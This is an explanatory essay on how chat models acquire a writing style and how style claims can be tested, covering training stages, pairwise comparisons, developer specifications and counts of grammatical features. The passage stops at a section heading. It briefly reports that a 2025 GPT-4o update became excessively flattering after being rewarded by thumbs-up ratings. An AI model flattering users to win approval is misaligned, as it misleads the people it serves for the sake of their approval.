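# Measuring and Changing the Writing Style of Chat Models

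## What writing style means in a chat model and how it is set

A chat model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a language model that a developer has trained to answer people in conversation. A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers advertise these models' writing as well as their skill at mathematics or programming. In *GPT‑5.1* (2025), OpenAI announced a ChatGPT model with a warmer default tone, clearer explanations and closer attention to what users ask for. Claims about writing can't be checked against an answer key, as claims about mathematics can, so anyone testing them must first settle what counts as style and how a model comes to have one.

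### Style and substance

Style is a text's word choice, sentence shape, length, formatting and tone. Substance is its facts, its reasoning and how useful it is for the task. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT's "personalities", ready-made styles that a user picks from a menu, shows seven answers to the question of whether ants farm fungi. The Efficient answer is yes, "several ant species, mainly in the tribe Attini, cultivate fungi for food", followed by two plain sentences on how they do it. The Cynical answer is also yes and also describes the leaves and the underground gardens, but it ends with "Meanwhile, most humans can't keep a houseplant alive for three weeks." A reader would learn the same basic facts from either answer, so the two differ mostly in style.

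The answers have most, but not all, of their facts in common. The Cynical answer covers how the ants weed their crop and protect it with bacteria, which the Efficient answer leaves out. The Quirky answer says ants were running mushroom ranches "while dinosaurs were still wandering around", which is also a claim about dates that needs checking. OpenAI tells users that a personality does not change what ChatGPT can do, but even if the model's abilities stay the same, two readers can learn different facts.

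Formatting is harder to classify as style or substance. In OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, a help page about finer style settings, the same request for job interview tips gets a checklist under one setting and a paragraph under another. The checklist spells out the logistics (outfit, route, time, materials). The paragraph only reminds the reader to confirm them the day before, but it explains why research on the company helps. Someone packing a bag that evening would be better off with the checklist. The list is a formatting choice, but it also makes the answer more useful because the steps are easier to follow. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that step-by-step working raises the same difficulty, since it may make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. A workable rule is to count the list or the extra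 length as style, count the reader's success with the task as substance, and measure both.

Readers can judge meaning and form separately when asked to. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated the similarity of 90 pairs of answers, first overall and then separately for meaning and for form. The overall ratings correlated more strongly with the meaning ratings (0.71 with form held constant) than with the form ratings (0.33 with meaning held constant). The form ratings largely reflected visible layout. They correlated with whether both answers used lists (0.59) and how close they were in length (0.41).

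### How a default voice arises

A chat model's default voice is the style it uses when nobody has asked for a particular one. It develops over several stages of training.

The developer begins with pre-training. The model processes an enormous body of text, much of it web pages, along with books, academic papers and code. The training adjusts the model to give high probability to each next token (a word or part of a word) given the words before it. The result is called a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that base models complete text and do not follow instructions. A base model will continue a recipe if given the start of one, and will probably continue an argument if given the start of a forum dispute. It can therefore produce many styles and has no settled style of its own.

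Everything after pretraining is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on example requests paired with good answers, and the model learns both to answer requests and to write in the style of those answers. Other models can write the examples. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the recipe for Olmo 3, an openly documented model family. Its Instruct version was trained on about 2.2 million examples at this stage, some of them from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. One organisation's model can pick up the style of another company's models this way, even if nobody intended it.

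Fine-tuning shows the model what an answer looks like, but not which of two acceptable answers is better. To teach that, developers collect preferences by having a rater choose between two answers to the same request. The rater may be a person or a model judge, meaning a language model that rates or compares texts. As *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) notes, such a judge has usually been through preference training itself, so its preferences come partly from that training. The developer can use the collected choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores outputs to predict which ones people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the pairs. Olmo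 3 Instruct was trained this way on about 260,000 pairs, some of them judged by a GPT model. It then went through a round of reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts, with rewards that a program could verify.

Post-training strongly affects a model's writing style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares similar-length continuations that base models and their post-trained counterparts wrote from the same human-written openings, which ranged from news articles to short stories. Pangram, a program that classifies text as human or AI-written, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base ones. Models wrote both sets, so Pangram mostly detects something other than machine authorship. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, because the base models received bare text to continue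 while the post-trained models received a request in chat format. When both received bare text, in a test of three pairs of models, the flagging rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher for the post-trained models.

Which stage does it? The evidence points to more than one. In two openly documented training pipelines, Qiu and colleagues found that a model's characteristic ways of opening, closing and laying out an answer became pronounced during supervised fine-tuning. Later stages widened some differences between models, such as the use of headers, and narrowed others. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, followed a single Olmo model through four checkpoints as it continued stories from *The New Yorker*, measuring how unevenly each story moved from topic to topic. The base model fell 8.0% short of the human level of unevenness. The shortfall was 15.1% after fine-tuning,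 22.2% after preference training, and still 22.2% after reinforcement learning. So more than a third of the final gap was there before post-training began. (The step from base model to fine-tuning also includes a change of prompt format, so its share is uncertain.)

Many people suspect that raters' preferences cause chat models to overuse words such as "delve". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared a base Llama model, from Meta, with its post-trained version on scientific abstracts. Use of the verb "underscore" rose from 4 to 125 times per million words. They then showed people pairs of abstracts of equal length, one with many such words and one with few, and people chose the one with many 52.4% of the time. This margin is small, and the simple test behind it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent. Their fuller model, which allows for differences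 between raters and between texts, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. Training may well turn slight preferences into habits, but this experiment is only weak evidence that raters are responsible.

Post-training can amplify a stylistic habit or remove it, depending on the developer's choices. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted em dashes in short essays by twelve models and found 10.6 per 1,000 words from GPT-4.1, 9.1 from Claude Opus 4.6 and none from two Llama models. The base version of one of those Llama models produced a handful. The samples are small, with ten essays per model in each condition, but the difference between zero and about ten per 1,000 words is large.

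### Where a style instruction can enter

A style instruction is any request about how to write, and training builds one most deeply into a model. A developer who wants fewer headers can choose fine-tuning examples and preferences to match, and the change applies to every user who doesn't mention headers. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, treats many defaults as guidelines that context alone can override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

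The other methods change the text the model receives and leave its weights alone. A developer can place a system prompt before the conversation. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends using it to give Claude a role, since even one sentence affects behaviour and tone. Users of the chat apps can choose personality presets, and ChatGPT adds finer settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. They can also save custom instructions that apply to all their conversations. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the limit is 1,500 characters on a free account and 5,000 on most paid ones. Developers using the API don't have this feature, but can use a system message to similar effect. Claude also has account-wide instructions, project instructions and selectable styles, as Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* explains.

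Users can also set the style in the request itself, by asking for an answer "in plain English" or "under 200 words". A user who cannot describe a style can supply a sample to imitate. Claude can build a custom style from writing that the user uploads to Anthropic's app, and Anthropic's guide to prompting calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer format and tone. Users can also influence the style by accident. The same guide warns that a prompt's formatting can affect the formatting of the answer, so a prompt full of bullet points may get bullet points back.

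These layers interact. A saved preference for seriousness can mute a playful preset, and a request in the conversation can adjust either. ChatGPT's presets are also not supposed to govern everything the model writes. If a user with the Friendly preset asks for an email draft or some code, the style should fit the task. A tester who compares two models in an app with old custom instructions still switched on is not comparing their default styles.

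### Comparing two texts

In a pairwise comparison, a person says which of two texts they prefer, without scoring either. Most people find this easier than deciding whether a paragraph deserves a 6 or a 7 for style. Pairwise comparisons are the basis of much preference training and of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers to the same prompt.

Turning a heap of votes into a ranking takes a model of how votes come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a single number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the chance that A beats B is

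P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

where exp is the exponential function. Equal strengths give exp(0) = 1 and a chance of one half. As a pulls ahead of b the chance climbs towards 1 without reaching it. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to every strength changes nothing.

Suppose readers prefer A to B in 60 comparisons out of 100, and B to C in 70 out of 100. The odds for A over B are 60/40 = 1.5, and the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the odds, about 0.41. For B over C, the odds are 70/30, or about 2.33, and the difference is about 0.85. Nobody has compared A with C, but adding the two differences gives about 1.25. The formula then gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.25)), or about 0.78, of beating C. With many competitors and uneven numbers of votes, a computer uses logistic regression to find the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.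 Developers commonly train reward models with the same formula, replacing a and b with the scores of two answers.

Rating each model with one number is convenient, but it assumes that readers broadly want the same thing, and their tastes in style often differ. If half the readers love a chatty model and half can't stand it, it may score the same as a bland model that nobody minds. The number also mixes style with substance. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang imagine a terse, accurate model competing against a weaker one that gives long, flowery, well-formatted answers. We can't tell from a vote for either model why the reader chose it, so they add style features such as length to the regression.

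Models can also judge these comparisons, though how far to trust them is a separate question. Anand and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare base and post-trained continuations, showing each pair in both orders in case the judge favoured a position. The post-trained text won 94% of the fluency comparisons, counting ties as half. Pangram flagged almost all text of this kind, so prose can be easy to recognise as a chat model's and still be judged more fluent.

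### Three meanings of "better writing"

A developer's claim of better writing can therefore answer any of three questions, and OpenAI's announcement of GPT‑5.1 touches all of them.

OpenAI promised explanations with less jargon and fewer undefined terms. This is a claim about the quality of the default prose, which is what the model writes when the user hasn't asked for a particular style. Testing it requires readers to judge the prose, or at least a stated standard for good prose.

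OpenAI illustrated instruction following with a user who tells the model always to respond with six words. The older GPT‑5 acknowledged the rule in six words, but when asked where to travel in the summer, it answered in several sentences. GPT‑5.1 kept to six with "Consider Japan, Italy, Greece, Canada, Iceland." A program can check compliance by counting words, but the count doesn't measure whether a bare list of countries is good travel advice.

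OpenAI called the new default warmer, and its example answer to a stressed user opens with "I've got you, Ron". The answer then uses emoji headings, bullet points and an exercise in naming things one can see, touch and hear, as GPT‑5's answer did. The greeting changes the voice, but whether that is an improvement depends on what the user wanted.

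## Deciding what better writing should mean

OpenAI and Anthropic have written down how they want their models to write. Some of their aims are easy to check, but others are close to matters of taste. Neither company has offered much evidence for its claims of improvement.

### What the developers ask for

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to communicate in a way that maximises the user's understanding. Answers should be "lucid, succinct, and well-organized", and should by default avoid hyperbole, purple prose and clichés that add nothing to clarity. Questions should get direct answers. For example, a model asked for the capital of France should name Paris without first discussing French history and cuisine. The default tone is that of a colleague, frank and friendly without "lapsing into therapy speak". Complicated topics should get long answers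 and small talk short ones, so a fall in average length doesn't by itself show that a model's writing has improved or worsened.

OpenAI illustrates many of these aims with sample answers that it labels compliant or violating. In one example, a user asks how two apps agree on an encryption key. A dry, accurate answer is a violation, and so is one that describes an "intricate mathematical dance" in which "numbers whirl around". The approved answer explains the method plainly and remarks that it is elegant. In another example, about the orbits of planets, the approved answer ends by asking whether their precision makes the user wonder about other parts of astronomy. The rejected answer ends with a similar question in a more breathless tone. These two answers differ in degree, and someone who sorted them without seeing the labels might well disagree with OpenAI's choice.

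Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for developers, ranks readability above brevity: "If you have to choose between short and clear, choose clear." The guide addresses a problem with the reports the model writes after working for a long time with software tools. These can be full of arrows, stacked hyphenated compounds and labels that the model made up along the way and the user has never seen. Anthropic suggests telling the model to shorten a report by dropping details that wouldn't change what the reader does next, and to keep the remaining sentences whole. OpenAI asked for lucid and succinct answers without ranking the two, so a long, clear report could do better by Anthropic's standard than by OpenAI's.

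These documents describe intentions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls the Spec a target to train towards and evaluate against, and says that OpenAI's models do not yet meet it perfectly. With *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in February 2025, OpenAI released some early results on adherence, but these covered the Spec's principles in general. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside study of whether models follow their developers' published specifications, reports significant gaps.

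OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and the new version drops much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anyone who tests a model against the Spec therefore has to say which version they used, because a model released in November 2026 may break a style rule from 2025 that OpenAI no longer asks it to follow.

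### What they publish as evidence

For GPT‑5.1, OpenAI published pairs of answers from the old and new models and remarked that the new one's playfulness often surprised people in early testing. In one demonstration, the models were told to reply in exactly six words. GPT‑5.1 did so in all three of its replies and GPT‑5 in two of three. Both obeyed on the third question, which was why the user should travel to the suggested places, but GPT‑5's answer, "Rich culture, beautiful scenery, great food," is better written than GPT‑5.1's, "Scenery culture cuisine climate friendly locals."

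OpenAI's example of clearer explanation is about two baseball statistics. GPT‑5 recommends "WAR" for the full picture but never explains what it is. GPT‑5.1 leaves WAR out and spells out another abbreviation that GPT‑5 only glossed, but it also uses "HBP" (hit by pitch) without explaining it. Its answer is about 460 words long, compared with about 290 for GPT‑5's. A newcomer to baseball might well learn more from the longer answer, but OpenAI doesn't report asking any. OpenAI also chose the examples itself, so they show what it meant by "clearer" but not how often the new model achieves it.

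Anthropic offers even less evidence. In its Fable 5 guide, it says its suggested wording "mitigates" hard-to-follow reports but gives no measurement, although it cites its own testing for a different instruction in the guide, one against made-up progress reports. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says testers found that the new models communicate more clearly than their predecessors. The next sentence gives the models' speed and their price to the dollar, but Anthropic doesn't include with the clarity claim the number of testers, the task or the method of comparison. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still has a section on making final reports easy to follow, so the problem presumably remains.

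In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeats the claim about clarity but prefers another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, for editing. Both judgements could be right, since reporting on one's own work and improving someone else's prose are different tasks. Mowshowitz also notes that Opus 5.5 keeps its lead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, two benchmarks in which a judge evaluates finished work. These are closer to a writing test than a coding benchmark is, but a judge may prefer one business report to another for its analysis rather than its writing.

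At a town hall for developers in January 2026, someone told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that users found GPT‑5.2's writing "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT‑4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," Altman replied, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding and had limited capacity for anything else. A company's admission of a fault in its product deserves more trust than its praise, but Altman was responding to complaints and cited no measurement.

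Jared Friedman of Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, has a more pessimistic explanation. In a call for new companies, which Fogarty (2026) quotes in full in *Is AI getting *worse* at writing?*, he argues that the reward signals that make models good at code also flatten their voice. If he is right, more training of the same kind for code would keep damaging the writing, whereas Altman's explanation implies that OpenAI could fix it by paying attention to it. Friedman offers no data, and comparing GPT‑4.5 with GPT‑5.2 wouldn't show whether he is right, because the models differ in far more than the reward for code.

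### Three kinds of aim

The developers' aims fall into three kinds, depending on how one would test whether a model has met them. Some are constraints that a short program can check. Others are properties of the text that somebody has to judge. The rest are effects on readers, which a tester can't observe by inspecting the text.

| Aim | Kind | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Always reply in six words | Checkable constraint | A program counts six words in every reply, including those late in a long conversation |
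| No arrows in the final report | Checkable constraint | A text search finds none |
| No purple prose | Needs judgement | Readers who don't know which model wrote which text mark fewer showy passages in the new model's answers, and largely agree on which passages those are |
| Warm without being saccharine | Needs judgement | Readers find the new answers friendlier, and no more of them find the tone false |
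| Maximum understanding | Effect on readers | People answer more questions correctly after reading, in the same time or less |
| A report that a returning user can follow | Effect on readers | The user can say what happened and what they now have to decide |

As the six-word travel advice shows, a program can check with certainty whether a response meets such a constraint, but this is a narrow measure of success. It is narrower still under OpenAI's revised Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should work out what people actually want instead of following instructions word for word. Suppose a user sets the six-word rule for fun and later asks which of two medicines is safe to take with alcohol. A six-word answer passes the program's check but may leave out a warning the user needs.

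With the second kind, success depends on who is judging. In OpenAI's example of a warmer GPT‑5.1, a user has spilled coffee on themselves before a meeting. The model tells them that their brain "catastrophizes a tiny mishap into a character flaw" and offers to coach them through it. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had used the Spec to warn against therapy speak, and some readers would say this reply is an example. Almost any result can pass for an improvement unless a tester decides beforehand who the readers will be, what definition they will use and how large a difference will count.

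Tests of the third kind take the most work because they need a task as well as readers. For the baseball answers, a tester could randomly divide newcomers into two groups and give each group one explanation. One of the statistics, BABIP, is the rate at which balls hit into play become hits, and it depends partly on luck. The tester could then ask what will probably happen next season to a hitter whose BABIP has jumped from its usual .300 to .380. The correct answer is that it will probably fall, and both explanations contain it. GPT‑5 wrote "big spikes/dips in small samples often regress", and GPT‑5.1 wrote "He's probably going to cool off." If more of the people who read GPT‑5.1's explanation answer correctly, it explains this point better, even if some readers dislike its emoji.

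Approval is one of the effects writing has on readers, and it can conflict with the others. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT‑4o excessively flattering, which the Model Spec discouraged. *SpecEval* quotes OpenAI's explanation that an extra reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, was among the changes that contributed. A tester who counted only thumbs-up ratings could have recorded the update as a success.

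### Turning "remove mannered prose" into a test

Most style instructions ask for a property that takes judgement to assess. A tester can judge it more consistently by breaking the judgement into steps, and Anthropic's instruction against mannered prose is a good case to try. *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, a tutorial from DAIR.AI Academy, reproduces the instruction, whose short form is "Please remove all mannered prose." Anthropic defines mannered prose as prose that "substitutes metaphor and flourish for direct statement." For example, a mannered writer calls a parameter worth varying "a dial worth turning", and says that a point "earns its keep" when it still matters. Anthropic objects that such phrases make readers work harder so that the writer can show off, and that metaphors bring in connotations the writer didn't choose.

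A workable definition of a mannered phrase has to rely on the text, because nobody can observe the writer's wish to show off. A phrase is mannered if it is figurative and a literal phrase would convey just as much. The test for a single sentence then has three steps.

1. Mark every phrase that is not literally true of the thing it describes. A parameter is not a dial.
2. Write the plainest literal phrase that could replace it. If the sentence leaves the literal meaning unclear, count a fault.
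3. Otherwise, ask whether a reader would lose anything useful in the exchange. If not, count a fault.

"A dial worth turning" fails at the third step because the literal phrase "a parameter worth varying" is just as informative. "An antibody fits its target as a key fits a lock" passes if the reader is a beginner, because a literal version would lose the helpful picture of two matching shapes.

One sentence in the tutorial fails at the second step. It tells customers of a budgeting app that automatic imports give their budget "a clearer runway". The tutorial corrects this to say that automatic imports "can save you time". But in business, a runway is also how long money will last, and a customer could easily read it that way in a message about budgets. The editor had to choose a meaning, so the correction changed the substance as well as the style. This supports Anthropic's complaint that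 metaphors are imprecise.

Two people mark the same texts separately, and a phrase counts as mannered only if both mark it. The score is the number of these phrases per 1,000 words. Suppose an old model's answers to 50 prompts contain 90 mannered phrases in 20,000 words, and a new model's answers to the same prompts contain 30 in 15,000. The rates are 4.5 and 2.0, so the new model succeeds if the tester had said in advance that the rate must fall by at least half. The tester should also report the count per answer, here 1.8 and 0.6, because a model can lower its rate by padding. For example, adding 500 words of plain filler to a 500-word answer with four mannered phrases cuts the rate from 8 to 4, though all four phrases are still there.

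The rule misses faults that aren't metaphors. GPT‑5.1 finishes consoling the coffee-spiller with "That's the opposite of foolish — that's resilience." This scores zero because it contains no metaphor, but the contrast is there for effect and is surely the sort of flourish Anthropic had in mind. A tester could add a step for such contrasts, but would then need another for the next kind of ornament. The arrow chains that Anthropic complains about in its Fable 5 guide also score zero because they are literal, and so does a model that leaves out every difficult idea.

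The rule also catches harmless phrases. "Save you time", in the tutorial's own correction, is strictly speaking figurative, and two markers could easily disagree about it. "He's probably going to cool off" is also figurative, and the rule would count it as a fault because "his average will probably fall" is available. But a newcomer to baseball will understand "cool off" sooner than GPT‑5's literal "regress". A low score therefore shows that a model uses fewer needless metaphors, but a test of the third kind is needed to find out whether its readers are better off.

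### Whether the fault is in the text or in the repetition

Under Anthropic's definition, a mannered phrase is bad in itself, even the first time someone reads it. In July 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon argued instead that the models' prose is basically fine and grates because people see so much of it. Critics replied that good human writers stay fresh no matter how much of their work people read.

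Both sides have a point. Few people have read a single author for hours a day on subjects as different as tax and medicine, so we don't really know how fresh a good writer would seem at that volume. But a columnist can remember using a phrase last week and avoid it, while a model that starts a new conversation without access to earlier ones can't. Contrary to roon, a reader may reasonably count that as a defect in the writing and not just in the quantity.

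Scores for single texts can't settle the dispute because they don't measure how a writer's texts resemble each other. Suppose two writers each produce fifty essays, and every essay gets 8 out of 10 from a reader who sees only that essay. One writer opens each essay in a new way, while the other uses the same excellent opening every time. Any figure calculated from the separate scores would be identical for both writers, but anyone who read all hundred essays would find the second writer tiresome.

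Fogarty reports that the site Parse gave the same 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models and found "I'd" in a growing share of the answers. A single "I'd" does no harm to an answer, and a user can notice the habit only after reading many answers.

Low scores aren't decisive either. Most people who could rate a chat model's prose have already read a lot of it. If they mark down a paragraph for a familiar phrase, the score doesn't show whether the phrase is bad or they are sick of it. A model judge has a different limitation, since repetition across comparisons doesn't affect its judgments unless the tester shows it the earlier texts. Anand and colleagues' model judge preferred post-trained text, which fits roon's view that the prose is fine when read one piece at a time, but this doesn't show how a person would react to the fiftieth such text.

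An experiment could separate the two views by controlling what people read beforehand. Researchers would recruit people who have seen little chat-model prose and randomly assign them to read twenty pieces by one model, twenty by one good human author, or twenty by twenty different people. Everyone would then rate two new pieces, one by that model and one by that author. If those who read twenty different writers dislike the model's piece, the fault is at least partly in the text. If they like it and only those who read the model dislike it, the cause is repetition. The author's piece tests the critics' reply. If readers tire of the author as quickly as they tire of the model, roon is right that overexposure would spoil anyone's prose. If they tire only of the model, the critics are right that it lacks a variety that good writers have.

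A developer can remove faults in individual sentences one kind at a time, by an instruction or by training, and measure progress with a rule like the one for mannered prose. If the problem is repetition across answers, replacing an overused phrase with the same better phrase everywhere will make the new phrase overused too, so the developer has to make the model's answers differ more from one another.

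## Counting features of the text

The easiest way to test a claim about style is to count features of the text. A count can show that a new model uses fewer em dashes than its predecessor, or that both use far more than people do. The result depends heavily on which texts the tester compares, so choosing them takes most of the work.

### How to run a count

The tester gives every model the same prompts, because a cover letter and a ghost story call for different words. The tester also needs human writing on the same topics and in the same genre. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, took 12,000 human texts, from academic articles to film scripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave each model the first passage and asked it to write 500 more words in the same style. They then compared the model's text with the author's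 second passage, which had the same topic, genre and starting point.

Texts differ in length, so the tester converts each count to a rate. If a model uses six em dashes in 1,500 words, its rate is 6 / 1,500 × 1,000 = 4 per 1,000 words. If people writing on the same topics use 30 in 20,000 words, or 1.5 per 1,000, the model uses them about 2.7 times as often.

The way a tester averages can change the result. Suppose a 50-word reply contains one dash and a 1,450-word essay contains five. Pooling the two texts gives 4 dashes per 1,000 words, while averaging their separate rates, 20 and 3.4, gives 11.7. Either method works if the tester uses it for both sets of writing being compared. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) acknowledge that in *SlopBench*, a comparison of 18 models' writing, they averaged text by text for the models but pooled the human writing, which gives the models' short answers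 extra weight.

Rare words cause a different problem, because a word can have a very high ratio even if the model seldom uses it. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) found the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often in 2,000 pieces of creative writing from Google's gemma-3-12b as in human text. Ratios of this size arise because people almost never write the word. If people use a word once in 100 million words and a model uses it once in 100,000, the ratio is 1,000, yet the word would appear only about once in a novel's worth of the model's output. The usual remedy is to exclude words below a frequency threshold. When Reinhart and colleagues compared whole vocabularies, they included only words that people used more than once per million words.

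A single odd text can also distort a ratio. One base Llama model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it repeated the name 308 times in one document. Paech and colleagues guard against this by counting a pattern as overused only if it appears in answers to at least three different prompts.

### Comparing whole vocabularies

A tester who doesn't know in advance which words to look for can compare all of them at once. A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Let P(w) be word w's share of the human text, Q(w) its share of the model's text, and M(w) the average of the two. Then

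JSD = ½ Σ P(w) log₂(P(w) / M(w)) + ½ Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w) / M(w))

where each sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The result is 0 bits if the two distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no words in common.

If a vocabulary has only two words, "big" and "large", and people use them equally often, P is (0.5, 0.5). If the model uses "big" three times as often as "large", Q is (0.75, 0.25), and M, the average of P and Q, is (0.625, 0.375). The human sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.8) + 0.5 × log₂(1.333), or about 0.047. The model's sum is 0.75 × log₂(1.2) + 0.25 × log₂(0.667), or about 0.051. The divergence is the average of the two sums, about 0.049 bits.

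Whether 0.049 bits is a large divergence depends on how much human texts differ from one another, since even two passages by the same author never have quite the same distribution of words. The model is hardly unusual if two human samples of the same size diverge by 0.045 bits, but very unusual if they diverge by 0.005. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) applies the same idea to grammar. It scales the gap between model and human writing by the ordinary variation between two consecutive human passages.

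### The grammar of model prose

In the peer-reviewed journal *PNAS*, Reinhart and colleagues counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. They tested six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and four versions of Llama 3. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", at 5.3 times the human rate. It used nominalisations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", at 2.1 times the human rate. It used passives that don't name who acted about half as often as humans did. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates than the post-trained versions, and larger models were no closer to those rates than smaller ones.

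These habits are strong enough to identify a text's source. The researchers trained a classifier on the 66 rates alone to identify which of seven sources, six models and the human authors, had produced a passage. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and misclassified only 4.2% of model texts as human.

Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, found the opposite for participles. In samples of 25,000 sentences, journalists used 1,736 participial clauses and the models used 1,116. These were base models from 2023, and the difference in training probably explains much of the conflict. Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, repeated the comparison with post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5. Participial phrases such as "killing all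 on board" were now among the constructions that most distinguished the models from the journalists. Findings about "how AI writes" should therefore name the models and their stage of training.

Gude and colleagues asked each model to write the opening paragraph of a *New York Times* article. The newer models' sentences averaged about 26 to 30 tokens, while the journalists' averaged 22. About a third of the journalists' sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 1% to 4% of the newer models'. The newer models used a narrower range of constructions than either the journalists or the older models, and tended to leave out names, dates and measurements. GPT-4o, unlike the others, used very few quotations.

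But the comparison isn't entirely fair. Although the topics matched, the models received only a headline and the first three words, while the journalists had the facts of the story. A model may leave out quotations because it would have to invent them, and Gude and colleagues suspect that training models not to make up facts causes this.

### Features that may make prose hard to read

In 2026, many readers complained that AI prose had become hard to follow. The University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* discusses "Claudish", a nickname for the compressed English of Claude Code and other coding agents, which includes phrases such as "load-bearing" and "gated on". In October, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for a measurable basis for such complaints in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* by counting features that earlier experiments had linked to slower or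 more difficult reading.

| Feature | Example from a model | Why it may slow a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word sequence | "verified red" | People read unexpected words more slowly |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to reclassify the word |
| Inanimate subject with a verb that normally takes a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers use the subject to work out who is doing what |
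| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, and the optional signpost is missing |
| Stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | It may be unclear which nouns belong together |
| Long dependency | "guitar" and "teaches", eight words apart | The reader has to remember the first word until the second arrives |

The study covers 14 models. Nine are at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five are small Llama and Olmo models. Clark and colleagues collected 120 casual chats in which another model played the user, 45 coding sessions, and 980 responses to school essay assignments. They compared the chats with film and television subtitles, the coding sessions with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the essays with 2,934 highly rated essays by American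 students in grades 6 to 12.

All nine of the larger models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects than the human writers. In conversation, most also had longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and more relative clauses without "that".

The finding about all nine models depends on the comparison with students' essays. The researchers didn't score the human subtitles or StackExchange posts for inanimate subjects or for nouns used as verbs. They used those same texts to define which word sequences were rare, so they had no independent human figure for rarity in chat or coding either. Schoolchildren are a weak baseline for dense prose. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) found that student reports were less dense than both model text and expert writing. Part of the gap between models and students may therefore reflect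 the students' lack of practice. This can't explain the whole gap, because the model text was also denser than the experts' writing.

Clark and colleagues also devised a comparison that needs no human sample. They translated each model's sentences into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after translation, the model had used it where another wording could express the same content. Rare word sequences became less common for almost all of the larger models in all three settings, and the same was largely true of nouns used as verbs and inanimate subjects. Relative clauses with "that" became more common and those without it less common, which suggests that the models tend to omit optional words.

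Translation software's preference for common phrasing wouldn't alone explain the fall in rare sequences, because it would remove unusual wording from anyone's text. The rare sequences hardly fell for the Llama models or the base version of Olmo. Within the Olmo family, the effect grew from the base model to the post-trained one and again to the version trained to reason at length. The effects were weaker in the essays, where stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models.

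Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of these the two models' 95% intervals did not overlap. The developers' announcements lack this kind of evidence. The results come from only ten chats, five coding sessions and 70 essays per model, so they are much better evidence of a general shift than of any particular difference.

The study didn't test how quickly or how well people understand these chats. The word "hard" in its title rests on earlier experiments with human-written sentences. Some of the features are harmless in practice, since few adults will stumble over "the job you hate". Familiarity may also help. The computer scientist Yuntian Deng told the University of Waterloo in an interview that people who get used to Claudish can understand it immediately. A comprehension test is still needed, and the counts are a good reason to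 run one.

### A possible cause of the density

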